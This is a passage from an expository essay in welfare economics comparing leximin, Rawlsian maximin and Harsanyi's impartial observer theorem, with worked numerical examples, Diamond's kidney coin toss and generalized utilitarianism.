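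We could add that if one position is at least as good as another, all rational, informed people rank it at least as high. This is plausible, since an informed person would know the facts about welfare, and it seems irrational to believe that one life is better while preferring the other. It also yields the acceptance principle. If Ben finds z at least as good as x for himself, then it is at least as good for him, so Carl must rank it at least as high. But it also implies that when two rational, informed people have opposite preferences about a pair, neither position is at least as good as the other. With a large population, this makes almost any two people incomparable, just as the unanimity rule did.

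The remaining possibility is that rational preferences match the facts about welfare exactly. Then all rational observers agree, and uniformity is true after all. But at least one of Olga and Neil must be irrational. We also can't work out Robert's fully rational preferences by studying Robert alone, because they would have to match Sarah's. If Sarah had never existed, his ideal preferences might have been different, even if he doesn't care about her. They might also be far from anything he actually values.

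Worse, the account is now circular. One life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and people are rational partly because they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then counting people as rational only if their beliefs about mathematics are true.

They think this last position is consistent and may be the best available to someone who bases welfare on extended preferences, but they recommend looking elsewhere. Besides structuralism, they suggest that the strength of a desire might be a basic fact that we can compare between people, as when we say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. Few people have explored this idea, which would make observers unnecessary. The trilemma doesn't apply to hedonists or to Adler, though Adler still has to deal with disagreement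 between observers' judgements.

### Whether policy needs uniform observers

Perhaps it was a mistake to look for uniformity. People can disagree morally even when they compare welfare in the same way. Given the same table, Carl might add up the columns while Dina focused on the worse-off person. On this view, observers should identify with other people out of mutual respect and tolerance, and let other people's good form part of their own idea of the good. They should accept that they can do this only up to a point.

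This requires much less of observers than Harsanyi did, and it works well when they share a rule that doesn't depend on the disputed comparisons. But if Carl and Dina both want to maximise total welfare, they can fully respect each other and still recommend opposite policies.

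## Ranking policies when only better and worse can be judged

Suppose everyone now accepts a single extended ordering that compares only levels of welfare. From best to worst, the six positions are (x, Ana), (z, Ben), (y, Ben), (y, Ana), (x, Ben), (z, Ana). We can still label them 10, 9, 6, 5, 2 and 1, but only the order of these numbers is meaningful. The government still needs a rule that turns this list into a ranking of x, y and z.

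### The restriction in Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that use less information, only Ana's ranking of the policies and, separately, Ben's. The economists d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) restate it in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* using the strong Pareto principle, which says that one policy is better than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. If a rule handles all possible preferences, satisfies strong Pareto and independence, and uses no comparisons between people, then it makes somebody a dictator.

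The case of two people, Ana and Ben, shows why. Independence and strong Pareto together imply that the labels of the policies don't matter. So if the rule puts x above y when Ana prefers x and Ben prefers y, it must follow Ana in every disagreement, which makes her a dictator. If it puts y above x, Ben is the dictator. Otherwise, the rule must call every disagreement a tie. But suppose Ana's ranking were x, y, z and Ben's were y, z, x. They would disagree about x and y and about x and z, so all three policies would tie. That violates strong Pareto, because both people prefer y to z.

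Because such a rule makes no comparisons between people, its ranking of policies must not change when we replace Ana's numbers with any others in the same order, and independently do the same for Ben's. With extended sympathy, the ranking must stay the same only if the new numbers preserve the order of all six positions together. Doubling only Ben's numbers can change the ranking, because it would lift Ben under z above Ana under x. A rule can therefore treat a disagreement in which Ana is the worse-off person differently from one in which Ben is.

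### Matching positions without regard to names

In *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles*, Suppes (1966) proposed a cautious way to use this information, called the grading principle. One policy beats another if we can match their positions one to one so that each position in the first is at least as good as its partner and at least one is better. For example, we can match Ana under x with Ben under z, and Ben under x with Ana under z. Since 10 exceeds 9 and 2 exceeds 1, x beats z.

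Ben prefers z, and he would drop from second place in the list to fifth. The principle gives this no weight, because it ignores who is in which position. In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, Sen notes that utilitarians and supporters of leximin both accept every ranking the principle produces. He thinks ignoring people's identities is most objectionable where personal liberty is involved. For example, if Ben does well under z because it lets him practise his religion, it seems wrong to treat Ana's doing well under x as a substitute.

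The principle doesn't rank x and y, because 10 is greater than 6 but 2 is less than 5. It doesn't rank y and z either. Suppes knew that his principle often gives no answer. In one of his examples, one outcome gives one player the best of seven results and the other player the worst, while another outcome gives them the third and fourth best. The second outcome seemed fairer to him, but the principle cannot rank it above the first.

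### Hammond's equity axiom and leximin

Peter Hammond proposed an axiom for cases like this. Suppose the choice between two policies affects the welfare of only two people. One is worse off than the other under both policies, and they disagree about which policy is better. Then the policy that the worse-off person prefers is at least as good as the other policy. Hammond told Mongin (2019), in *Interview of Peter J. Hammond*, that the idea was essentially already in a 1973 book by Sen, and perhaps even in claims by Pigou and Dalton in 1920 that transfers from rich to poor raise social welfare.

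We can now ask which rules satisfy these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule handles every possible extended ordering.
- Independence: the ranking of two policies depends only on the positions in those two.
- Strong Pareto, as above.
- Anonymity: if people traded places in the same way under every policy, the ranking of the policies would stay the same.
- Hammond's equity axiom.

With at least three policies, the only such rule is leximin. It ranks policies by how well off their worst-off position is, breaks ties by the second worst-off, and so on. A rule that stopped at the worst-off position would rank 2 and 6 equal to 2 and 9, which violates strong Pareto. Hammond and Steven Strasnick each published a theorem of this kind in 1976, and d'Aspremont and Gevers published a version in 1977.

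The equity axiom doesn't apply directly to x and y, since Ben is the worse-off person under x and Ana is under y. But we can still derive a ranking:

1. Suppose z had put Ana at 6 and Ben at 5, which is y with the names swapped. Unrestricted domain lets us suppose this, and independence guarantees that changing z doesn't affect the ranking of x and y.
2. Ben is now worse off than Ana under both x and z. He prefers z and she prefers x, so z is at least as good as x by the equity axiom.
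3. By anonymity, y and this version of z are equally good. If 5 for Ana and 6 for Ben beat the reverse, then trading places would make the reverse win, and it can't both win and lose. So y is at least as good as x.
4. To rule out a tie, borrow a step from Sen's proof. Suppose z had instead put Ana at 4 and Ben at 3. By the equity axiom z is again at least as good as x, but both people prefer y to z. So y is better than x.

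Step 4 would have been enough by itself, but the swap makes it easier to see why names don't matter. We already know that x is better than the real z, so the full order is y, x, z. This is the leximin order, because the worst-off positions in y, x and z are 5, 2 and 1.

The same reasoning covers any two policies for two people. When one policy has the better worst-off position, the grading principle applies if its other position is also at least as good as the other policy's. If its other position is worse, step 4 applies. When the worst-off positions are equally good, the policy with the better other position ranks higher, and if those positions are also equally good, the policies tie.

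With more people, one has to show that these conflicts between two people settle the remaining cases. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, found that, given unrestricted domain and independence, a rule that is equitable whenever all but two people are indifferent is equitable in general, whether "equitable" means following leximin or following Suppes's principle.

### Arrow's use of the result

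As Arrow acknowledges, the equity axiom comes close to assuming its conclusion. He discussed the new theorems as a sequel to his own in 1977 and again in his 1978 article. The 1978 account relies mostly on a result of d'Aspremont and Gevers, which replaces the equity axiom with two requirements that look weaker. The rule must use only welfare levels, and anyone whose welfare is the same under every policy must have no influence on the ranking.

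When the worse-off person prefers one policy, the better-off person prefers the other, and neither policy changes which of them is worse off, the four positions always come in the same order. From the top, they are the better-off person's favourite, the better-off person's other position, the worse-off person's favourite, and the worse-off person's other position. A rule that uses only levels must therefore decide all such cases the same way. Treating them all as ties would violate strong Pareto, so the rule must either always favour the worse-off person, which leads to leximin, or always favour the better-off person, which leads to leximax. Leximax starts from the best-off position and would rank our policies x, z, y.

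To exclude leximax, it is enough to assume one case in which the best-off person disagrees with everyone else and doesn't get their way. Arrow remarks on the irony that social choice theory had arrived at something like Rawls's difference principle, which favours the worst off, though it used utility rather than the goods Rawls had in mind.

He also worried that the conclusion depends too heavily on the small assumption. Robert Nozick had stressed to him that the rest of the argument treats the best off and the worst off symmetrically, so assuming a single case in which the best-off person does prevail would yield leximax instead. Most of us would find that assumption much less attractive, but only because we hold a moral view about the worse off that extended sympathy doesn't supply. Nor can we use the utilitarian argument that the same goods usually do more for people who have less, because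 the ordering contains no information about the size of gains.

### Why levels can't be added

Here are three ways of labelling the six positions, all with the same order.

| Labels, best position to worst | Total for x | Total for y | Total for z | Ranking by total | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 6, 5, 2, 1 | 12 | 11 | 10 | x, y, z | y, x, z |
| 10, 9, 8, 7, 2, 1 | 12 | 15 | 10 | y, x, z | y, x, z |
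| 10, 9, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 7 | 10 | x, z, y | y, x, z |

An observer who knows only levels has no reason to choose one row over another, so we can't use the totals to decide where y ranks. But the totals always rank x above z, as the grading principle requires.

Leximin has the opposite limitation. If we add 5 to each of Ben's original numbers, all gains and losses and the order of the totals stay the same. But the lowest levels become 7, 5 and 1, so leximin ranks x first. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that independence, strong Pareto and anonymity lead to utilitarianism if we can compare only gains and losses. The same conditions lead to leximin if we can compare only levels, provided that we also ignore unaffected people and exclude leximax.

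Leximin needs no unit comparisons, but d'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that this makes it much easier to apply once an observer has started comparing people. They think it most natural to allow comparisons of both levels and units. In the interview, Mongin cited a 1978 paper by Robert Deschamps and Gevers whose axioms, when both are allowed, leave essentially only leximin and utilitarianism. Hammond replied that choosing between these two seems to require deeper principles. He later moved towards utilitarianism.

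### Tiny gains for the worst off

Suppose an expensive treatment would raise Ben from 2 to 2.1 under x, and paying for it would lower Ana from 10 to 3. Ben is worse off than Ana with or without the treatment, so providing it is at least as good as not providing it under the equity axiom, and better under leximin. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, gives a more extreme case, in which medical procedures keep some people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduces everyone else to poverty. He also notes that someone who can't get much pleasure from anything may be the worst-off person, and policy would then focus on them even though extra income does them little good.

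Sen replies that the objection makes sense only if we can compare gains with losses. The four numbers in Ben's case are 10, 3, 2.1 and 2, so Ana loses 7 and Ben gains 0.1. If we can compare only levels, we could just as well write 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 2, and then Ana loses 0.1 while Ben gains 7.8. The size of Ben's gain then has no meaning, so nobody can object that it is tiny.

This is a good defence for an observer who can't compare the sizes of gains and losses, but people often do compare them, as in the example of the donor and the mosquito nets. The equity axiom leads to leximin whether or not sizes can be compared, so someone who accepted the axiom only because sizes were meaningless should reconsider it once they have measured some.

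Arrow's version of the objection holds even if utility has no units. If a change benefits everyone except the worst-off person, who is unaffected, leximin recommends it. If the same change also costs the worst-off person one grain of rice, which they would slightly rather keep, leximin rejects it, however much everyone else gains. We measure this small loss in rice, not in utility. If we require that a sufficiently small difference in goods should not overturn a clear improvement, no rule satisfies all the conditions, which gives us another impossibility theorem. A defender of leximin has to accept that any loss to the worst off matters, however small.

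Arrow's practical example is saving for later generations, whom we usually expect to be better off than we are. If we gave strict priority to the worst off, we would not save for them, but most people think some investment is worthwhile if later generations gain more than we give up.

### One person against many

Sen thinks that the equity axiom is appealing when two people are in conflict and we know only levels. He is much less comfortable with what happens when we apply it to larger groups. Ed, Fay and Gus face three other policies:

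| Policy | Ed | Fay | Gus |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| q | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| r | 1 | 6 | 9 |

The choice between p and q does not affect Gus. Ed is worse off than Fay under both and prefers p, so p is at least as good as q. The choice between q and r does not affect Fay. Ed is worse off than Gus and prefers q, so q is at least as good as r. Therefore p is at least as good as r, although both Fay and Gus prefer r. Each step weighs Ed against only one other person, but together the steps let him outweigh two, and with more steps he could outweigh a billion.

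Sen traces this to the apparently harmless idea that unaffected people shouldn't count, one version of which is called the "elimination of indifferent individuals". The defence that worked against tiny gains doesn't help here, because we can count how many people would be better off without knowing by how much. Sen still thinks the two-person case counts against utilitarianism, which may favour the better-off person if that person has more to gain.

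### Rawls's primary goods

Rawls also gives priority to the worst off, but he identifies them by their share of primary goods, such as opportunities, income and wealth, which people need whatever their plans in life. His difference principle permits inequalities only if they improve the position of the least advantaged. He gives liberty priority over the other primary goods. He meant the difference principle for choosing a society's basic institutions, so applying it to a single policy simplifies his view.

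The two approaches can disagree about Ana and Ben. Suppose x would give both of them a higher income than y, but would close the concert hall that Ben values most. If income is the only primary good at stake, the difference principle favours x. Leximin favours y, because the observer has imagined having Ben's tastes and put him at 2 under x. Rawls can reply that he doesn't need to imagine anyone's tastes, and so doesn't ask people to regard their own attachments as replaceable. His method also wouldn't give Ben more money for having expensive tastes because, as Arrow points out, it counts people with equal incomes as equally well off whatever they like to consume.

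Rawls also thought that cases like Arrow's medical procedures would not arise in practice, because in a just society raising the prospects of the better off continually improves those of the worst off. Arrow answers that one can easily think of changes that help the rich and hurt the poor, such as cutting welfare payments and the top rates of income tax. And if everyone's prospects did rise together, the difference principle and utilitarianism would lead to the same policies.

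Arrow's hardest case for primary goods is a haemophiliac who, in 1973, needed about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. If we compare only incomes, we miss this difference. If we add health to the list of primary goods, we have to decide how much health is worth how much income, and people with different aims will answer differently. Arrow thinks this is in principle as difficult as comparing people's utilities. An observer using extended sympathy doesn't need a separate index of goods, but must judge what it is like to live with haemophilia, that income and that person's tastes.

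## Ranking policies with an equal chance of being anyone

Leximin puts y first, but it uses only the order of the six positions. Carl, who drew up the table in the first section, can also compare lotteries over positions. According to Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem, a rational observer with an equal chance of being Ana or Ben must rank the policies by average vNM utility. Averaging Carl's numbers puts x first.

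### From lotteries to averages

The argument needs a moral premise to connect Carl's choices with what is right. The premise in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025) is roughly that one prospect is at least as good as another if and only if a rational and sympathetic observer, with an equal chance of taking anyone's place, would like the first at least as much as the second. If that is true, we can find the best policy by working out what Carl would choose in that situation.

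Suppose first that Carl's preferences over lotteries on pairs obey expected utility theory. His ranking is then complete and consistent, and any position between two others matches some lottery between them. He can also swap a prize in a lottery for one he finds equally good without making the lottery better or worse. We can therefore give each pair a number v(x, i), just as we gave numbers to Ana's preferences over policies. Carl's best position is being Ana under x and his worst is being Ana under z, so we set these at 10 and 1. If he finds being Ben under y exactly as good as a 5/9 chance of being Ana under x and a 4/9 chance of being Ana under z, then

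v(y, Ben) = 5/9 × 10 + 4/9 × 1 = 6.

This step puts all six positions on one scale. It doesn't rank the policies, and Carl might still be judging every position by his own tastes.

Now suppose Carl has an equal chance of being Ana or Ben. Each policy is then a lottery for him, and we can replace each position in it with the matching lottery between being Ana under x and being Ana under z. The table gives the chance of getting the better of these two.

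| Policy | If he is Ana | If he is Ben | Overall chance | Average of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 6 |
| y | 4/9 | 5/9 | 1/2 | 5.5 |
| z | 0 | 8/9 | 4/9 | 5 |

All three policies have become lotteries over the same two positions, so Carl simply takes the one with the best chance of the better position. The overall chance is an average because that is how probabilities combine, and this is where the adding up in the theorem comes from. For n people, the observer ranks policies by

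W(x) = (1/n)[v(x, 1) + … + v(x, n)].

So far, Carl might have put being Ben under y at 6 because he himself likes what Ben would get. The acceptance principle, extended to lotteries, rules this out. Carl's numbers for Ben and Ben's own vNM utilities then represent the same preferences, so they can differ only in their zero and unit:

v(x, i) = αᵢ + ρᵢuᵢ(x), where ρᵢ is positive.

Measure each person's own utility from 0 for their worst policy to 1 for their best. Ana's utilities for x, y and z are then 1, 4/9 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 4/7 and 1. Carl's numbers are 1 + 9u for Ana and 2 + 7u for Ben, so his average is

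1.5 + 4.5u(Ana) + 3.5u(Ben).

This step ties the average to Ana's and Ben's own preferences. The 1.5 is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but the two weights do. They come from Carl's judgement that the distance between Ana's worst and best positions is 9, while the distance between Ben's is 7. Neither the theorem nor Ana's and Ben's preferences determine these numbers.

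The usual statement of the theorem gives everyone a weight of 1/n by measuring each person's utility on a scale that already includes the observer's comparisons, which makes Carl's contribution easy to overlook. As Mongin points out, we could rescale one person's vNM utilities and get unequal weights without violating any of the premises.

The last premise, uniformity, gives every observer the same ranges as Carl, 9 and 7, so they all arrive at the same averages. Carl's own calculation doesn't change. Without uniformity, Carl and Dina keep their separate formulas.

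Someone who favours leximin can accept Carl's whole table and still choose y over x, because being Ben under x is the worst of the four positions involved. Carl takes the gamble, since he stands to gain 5 as Ana and lose only 4 as Ben. (To call Carl's rule utilitarian in the traditional sense, we must also assume that vNM utility measures well-being, as Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes.)

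### Vickrey's observer keeps his own tastes

In 1945, Vickrey imagined someone choosing which of several economies to join, with an equal chance of "landing in the shoes of each member". In 1960 he compared this person to a prospective immigrant who knows how incomes are distributed in each country but not which income he will have. The immigrant evaluates every income by his own preferences.

Mongin shows that this also leads to an average, but of one person's utility for different incomes. To get a single ranking for society, Vickrey has to assume that everyone has the same preferences over lotteries on incomes. Suppose one economy pays its two members $16,000 and $100,000, and another pays them $50,000 each. An observer whose utility is the square root of income, in thousands of dollars, gets an average utility of 7 from the first and about 7.07 from the second, so he joins the second.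 An observer whose utility is simply income gets averages of 58 and 50, so he joins the first. Pattanaik objected that people's preferences over lotteries do differ, and there seems to be no reason why they shouldn't.

Mongin thinks the assumption hid a deeper problem, which is that the ranking generally depends on the observer's own tastes. It doesn't if extra income matters less to people the more they have and the total to be divided is fixed, because an equal division then has the highest average whichever utility function the observer uses. But if x closes the concert hall that Ben values most, a Vickreyan observer who dislikes music will count this as no loss. Although he doesn't know which position he will occupy, he still gives his own tastes a special status, and Mongin doubts that this is impartial enough for a moral judgement.

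### Why the chances should be equal

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, offers two justifications for assuming an equal chance of being anyone. One is the principle of indifference, associated with Laplace, which says that someone with no evidence favouring any possibility should treat them all as equally likely. In a footnote, he adds that we can also read the assumption as a purely moral principle that everybody's interests deserve the same weight from the start.

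A well-known problem with the principle of indifference is that its answer depends on how we list the possibilities. Take a society of one landowner and 99 labourers. If the possibilities are people, the observer has a 1/100 chance of being the landowner. If they are social classes, he has a 1/2 chance, and the landowner's interests count for as much as those of all the labourers together. If we list people because each person matters equally, we are relying on Harsanyi's moral principle and not on a fact about ignorance.

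The moral reading avoids this problem, but it assumes equal weights from the start, which is part of why Mongin prefers to start from ignorance alone. A utilitarian might answer that every valid argument contains its conclusion in some sense. Still, someone who doubted that everyone's gains should count equally would have little reason to accept the premise.

One could also accept the ignorance and use no probabilities at all. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four criteria for such choices, including Laplace's. With Carl's table, they don't agree:

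- Laplace's principle, with equal chances, ranks the policies x, y, z.
- Maximin, which looks at the worst outcome of each option, ranks them y, x, z.
- Hurwicz's criterion takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes. It puts x first unless the weight on the worst is at least 4/7.
- Minimax regret looks at how much worse the observer could do than if he had known who he was. Under x he might be Ben and miss 7, under y he might be Ana and miss 5, and under z he might be Ana and miss 9. So y comes first.

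Oddly, minimax regret makes the ranking of x and y depend on whether z is available. Without z, the most Carl could miss would be 4 under x and still 5 under y, so x would move above y. The other three criteria would not change the order of x and y. But we need a further reason to choose among them, because the observer's ignorance is the same in every case.

### Rawls's case for maximin

Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice*, imagines people choosing principles for their society from an "original position", in which a veil of ignorance hides their talents, social position and aims. He agrees that equal probabilities would be reasonable if these people assigned probabilities without any evidence, but he thinks they should not do so. In the revised edition, the veil excludes "all knowledge of likelihoods", and the people know very little even about what the possible societies are.

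Rawls doesn't recommend maximin for choices in general. He thinks it makes sense when the person choosing has reason to discount estimates of probability, cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and would risk a hardly acceptable outcome by choosing differently. He thinks the original position meets these three conditions well enough. His principles of justice guarantee a satisfactory minimum, including basic liberties, whereas under a principle of utility people might lose important liberties for the sake of greater benefits to others. The parties must also choose principles that will seem reasonable to their descendants.

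His numerical illustration gives the gains from three decisions in three possible circumstances, in hundreds of dollars:

| Decision | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| B | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin selects C, since its worst outcome is a gain of $500. This seems sensible, but C also has the highest average if the circumstances are equally likely, at about $633 against $433 for each of the others. The example is therefore no reason to prefer maximin to Harsanyi's rule.

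Expected utility theory can also accommodate two of Rawls's three conditions. Gains above a minimum have little utility for someone who cares little about them, and outcomes below it have very low utility if they would be terrible. An observer who maximises expected utility will then be cautious without a special rule. So the case for maximin depends mainly on whether the parties should avoid using probabilities. This is easier to defend for the parties in Rawls's original position than for Carl, who knows how many people there are and what each policy would do to each of them.

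### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi asks us to imagine someone in New York with two job offers: a tedious, badly paid job in the city, and an excellent job in Chicago that she can take only by flying there. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so under maximin she must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much she wants the other job. For the same reason, she could never cross a street. Rawls could say that this case fails his first condition, because we have good evidence about how often planes crash. But he acknowledges a similar problem in an abstract case, where one option yields either 0 or n and another yields either 1/n or 1. Maximin always favours the second option, even when n is a million, and Rawls admits that choosing it must become irrational at some point. He answers that real societies don't face such choices.

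Harsanyi also argues that people cannot avoid using probabilities. Someone offers you a free choice between two bets, one that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if she loses. If you take the first, you act as if her chance of winning were at least 1/2, and if you take the second, as if it were at most 1/2. In the same way, he argues, people who follow maximin act as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain.

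We can check this with x and y. If q is the chance of being the worse-off person, x is worth 10 − 8q and y is worth 6 − q. An observer who chooses y is acting as if q were at least 4/7, which is far from certainty. But maximin requires him to choose y whenever its worst position is better than x's, however small the difference. If y were worth 2.1 to both people, he would have to act as if q were at least 79/80, and this minimum approaches 1 as the advantage of y's worst position shrinks. So Harsanyi is right about maximin as a general rule, though a single cautious choice may be reasonable. His argument also shows only that a rational person acts as if he had some probabilities, which need not be equal.

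The philosopher Lara Buchak takes a middle position. She uses a decision theory that lets people give extra weight to worse outcomes without considering only the worst one, and concludes that a given benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is relatively worse off. An observer who followed this theory would choose y over x if they put more than 4/7 of the weight on the worse position, but would agree with Carl if they were only slightly cautious.

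Rawls and Harsanyi also appeal to what people could justify to their descendants. Harsanyi thinks this favours equal chances, since anyone except the worst-off person could complain that an ancestor had given that person's position undue priority. He also gives his own example of a small gain for the worst off, in which a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and only months to live even if treated. The difference principle favours treating the patient with cancer.

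Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, answered that the maximin principle applies to large institutions, not to a doctor's decisions. Harsanyi replied that a country must also decide whether its health service should favour the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill, a choice that may affect several hundred thousand people. He asked how many people a situation must involve before different moral principles apply. Harsanyi's reply is a good one if scale is all that matters, but even a large health budget need not be one of a society's basic institutions.

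Rawls made a more important distinction in the same paper, between maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. He said that his reasons for the first did not depend on the second. The derivation of leximin from Hammond's equity axiom doesn't depend on it either, since it involves no lotteries. The Chicago job is therefore no objection to someone who accepts leximin on those grounds, but the case of the two patients is an objection, because it doesn't involve a lottery.

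### Average or total utility

Harsanyi's observer has one chance in n of being each person, so he ranks policies by average utility. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham wanted the greatest total utility. Both rules rank the policies for Ana and Ben the same way, because the totals of 12, 11 and 10 are twice the averages. Harsanyi notes that the rules agree whenever the number of people is constant but can disagree about population policy.

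Suppose a new policy, w, is like x except that it also brings a third person, Ivy, into existence at 3. The average falls from 6 to 5, while the total rises from 12 to 15. An observer who is certain to exist prefers x, because w reduces his chance of being Ana from 1/2 to 1/3. Yet w makes no actual person worse off, since Ana and Ben fare as well as they do under x.

Adding up also requires a meaningful zero, which averaging doesn't. If we subtract 4 from every number, Carl's preferences over lotteries stay the same, and so does the order of the averages, which are now 2 for x and 1 for w. But the totals become 4 for x and 3 for w, so their order reverses. When the number of people varies, a total is meaningful only if zero marks a particular kind of life, such as one that is neither better nor worse than not existing. We can't work out where that point is from Carl's comparisons between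 lives.

Suppose instead that the observer risks not existing: he has an equal chance of being Ana, Ben or Ivy, whether or not the policy creates Ivy. Under x he now has a 1/3 chance of never existing. If he values non-existence at 0 on the original scale, x is worth (10 + 2 + 0)/3 = 4 and w is worth 5, so he prefers w. With a fixed list of possible people and non-existence at 0, he always prefers the policy with the larger total welfare. The equal-chance assumption therefore supports either average or total utilitarianism, depending on whether we guarantee the observer a life.

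The second lottery is harder to make sense of. Ivy doesn't exist under x, so she has no tastes or circumstances there for Carl to adopt, and the acceptance principle gives him no ranking to follow. He has to decide how non-existence compares with her life at 3. If he put it above 3, he would prefer x after all. It is also unclear how many possible people to include. If there are infinitely many, and we can list them one after another, he can't have the same chance of being each, because the chances would add up to either zero or infinity.

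Both versions have consequences that many people reject. The total version can rank an enormous population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one in which everyone flourishes, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Under the average version, creating a miserable person can count as an improvement if everyone else is even more miserable. The average version also makes the value of a new life depend on people whom that life cannot affect, which is called the "Egyptology" objection. If Ivy would live at 7, adding her to Ana and Ben raises the average from 6 to about 6.3. But if we also count two ancient Egyptians who lived at 12, adding her lowers the average from 9 to 8.6, so we would have to find out how well the Egyptians lived before deciding whether to create Ivy.

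## Weakening the assumptions of the impartial observer theorem

Harsanyi's formula depends on all of his assumptions. Without the acceptance principle, the observer might judge every position by his own tastes, as Vickrey's did. Without uniformity, Carl and Dina each have their own average. Harsanyi also assumed that the observer has the same chance of being anyone, that he obeys expected utility theory and, less visibly, that he treats a chance of being Ana just like a chance of something happening to Ana. Economists have tried giving up each of these assumptions.

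### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967, the American economist Peter Diamond criticised Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with an example that also raises a problem for the impartial observer. Ana and Ben both need a kidney, and the hospital has only one. Each has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it, and Carl accepts these numbers as comparable. The hospital can give the kidney to Ana or toss a coin for it. Diamond thought a fair-minded person might prefer the toss, because it gives Ben a chance. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, note that societies have used lotteries to allocate military service, kidney machines and school places, presumably for this reason.

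Carl has an equal chance of being Ana or Ben, so he faces these probabilities:

| What happens to Carl | Gift to Ana | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| He is Ana and gets the kidney | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| He is Ana and doesn't get it | 0 | 1/4 |
| He is Ben and gets the kidney | 0 | 1/4 |
| He is Ben and doesn't get it | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Under either plan, Carl has a 1/2 chance of getting the kidney, so both plans score 0.5 and he doesn't care which the hospital chooses. More generally, he values a lottery between two policies at the probability-weighted average of their values, so he can never think it better than both.

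Harsanyi replied in 1975 that he doubted whether tossing coins made anything fairer. Even if it did, he thought the toss would be unnecessary, because "the great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given every child an equal chance of being each person.

### Separating who one is from what happens

Grant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of lottery. An identity lottery determines who the observer will be, and they call its results "accidents of birth". An outcome lottery determines what happens in the society and gives people their real "life chances". The observer imagines the identity lottery, but Ana and Ben actually face the outcome lottery. In the basic version of the model, the observer faces the same outcome lottery whoever he turns out to be.

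The observer has a complete, consistent and continuous ranking of these combinations. The other axioms are:

- Acceptance, applied to outcome lotteries.
- Independence for individuals: if Ana finds two outcome lotteries equally good, mixing them in the same proportion into two others doesn't change how she ranks those others.
- Independence for the observer: the same holds for him, but only when he mixes chances of being different people and leaves the outcome lotteries alone.
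- Absence of unanimity: if one person strictly prefers one outcome lottery to another, somebody else has the opposite preference. This limits the theorem to cases where people disagree, which are the ones that call for an observer.

Write πᵢ for the chance of being person i, and Uᵢ(L) for that person's expected utility from the outcome lottery L. The axioms hold exactly when the observer's ranking has the form

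V(π, L) = π₁φ₁(U₁(L)) + … + πₙφₙ(Uₙ(L)),

where each φᵢ is a continuous, increasing function. This is called generalized utilitarianism.

The observer's independence axiom makes V an average of the numbers he assigns to being each person, weighted by his chances of being them. By acceptance, his numbers for being Ana must rank outcome lotteries as she does. Her expected utilities rank them the same way, so his numbers must be an increasing function of her expected utilities. Nothing so far makes that function a straight line. It had to be a straight line in Harsanyi's argument because Carl could replace being Ben under y with a lottery over what happens to Ana, and then multiply the lottery's chances by his chance of being Ben.

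Suppose that φ is the square root for both Ana and Ben. The scores in Diamond's example are then:

- Gift to Ana: ½√1 + ½√0 = 0.5
- Coin toss: ½√½ + ½√½ ≈ 0.71

The observer prefers the toss because the square root is concave. It rises less and less steeply, so raising Ben's expected utility from 0 to 1/2 adds more than lowering Ana's from 1 to 1/2 takes away. Grant and colleagues prove that an observer of this kind always likes life chances at least as much as the matching accidents of birth if and only if every φᵢ is concave.

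This can change the ranking of our three policies. An observer who accepts all of Carl's numbers but takes their square roots gets 2.29 for x, 2.34 for y and 2 for z, so y comes first. With the power 0.7 in place of the square root, x stays first. Two observers can therefore agree on every entry in the table, and on how Ana and Ben feel about risk, and still recommend different policies. (The square-root observer would like a coin toss between x and z even more than y.)

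Generalized utilitarianism is sensitive to unequal chances but not to unequal outcomes. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2020) describes a lottery in which two people do well together or badly together. In the hospital example, this would be a coin toss that gives either both patients a kidney or neither. Some egalitarians prefer it to a toss for one kidney, because neither patient ends up worse off than the other. But each patient's chance of a kidney is 1/2 in both cases, so the formula gives both tosses a value of 0.71.

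### Whether to treat the two lotteries alike

Harsanyi's formula is restored if we add a condition that Grant and colleagues call indifference between life chances and accidents of birth. Carl finds being Ana when Ben gets the kidney exactly as bad as being Ben when Ana gets it. Under the condition, he must then be indifferent between being Ana for certain and facing the toss, and having an equal chance of being either patient when the hospital gives the kidney to Ana. Both give him a 1/2 chance of the kidney. The condition makes every φᵢ a straight line, and we no longer need to assume that Ana and Ben obey independence.

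Whether an observer should accept this condition depends on why he has equal chances. If Carl is a self-interested person who doesn't know who he is, he gets the kidney with probability 1/2 under either plan, and it is hard to see why he should care where the chance comes from. But on Harsanyi's moral reading, the equal chances only represent equal concern, and no lottery has taken place. If the hospital gives the kidney to Ana, we can't tell Ben that he has already had his chance, so the condition seems much too strong.

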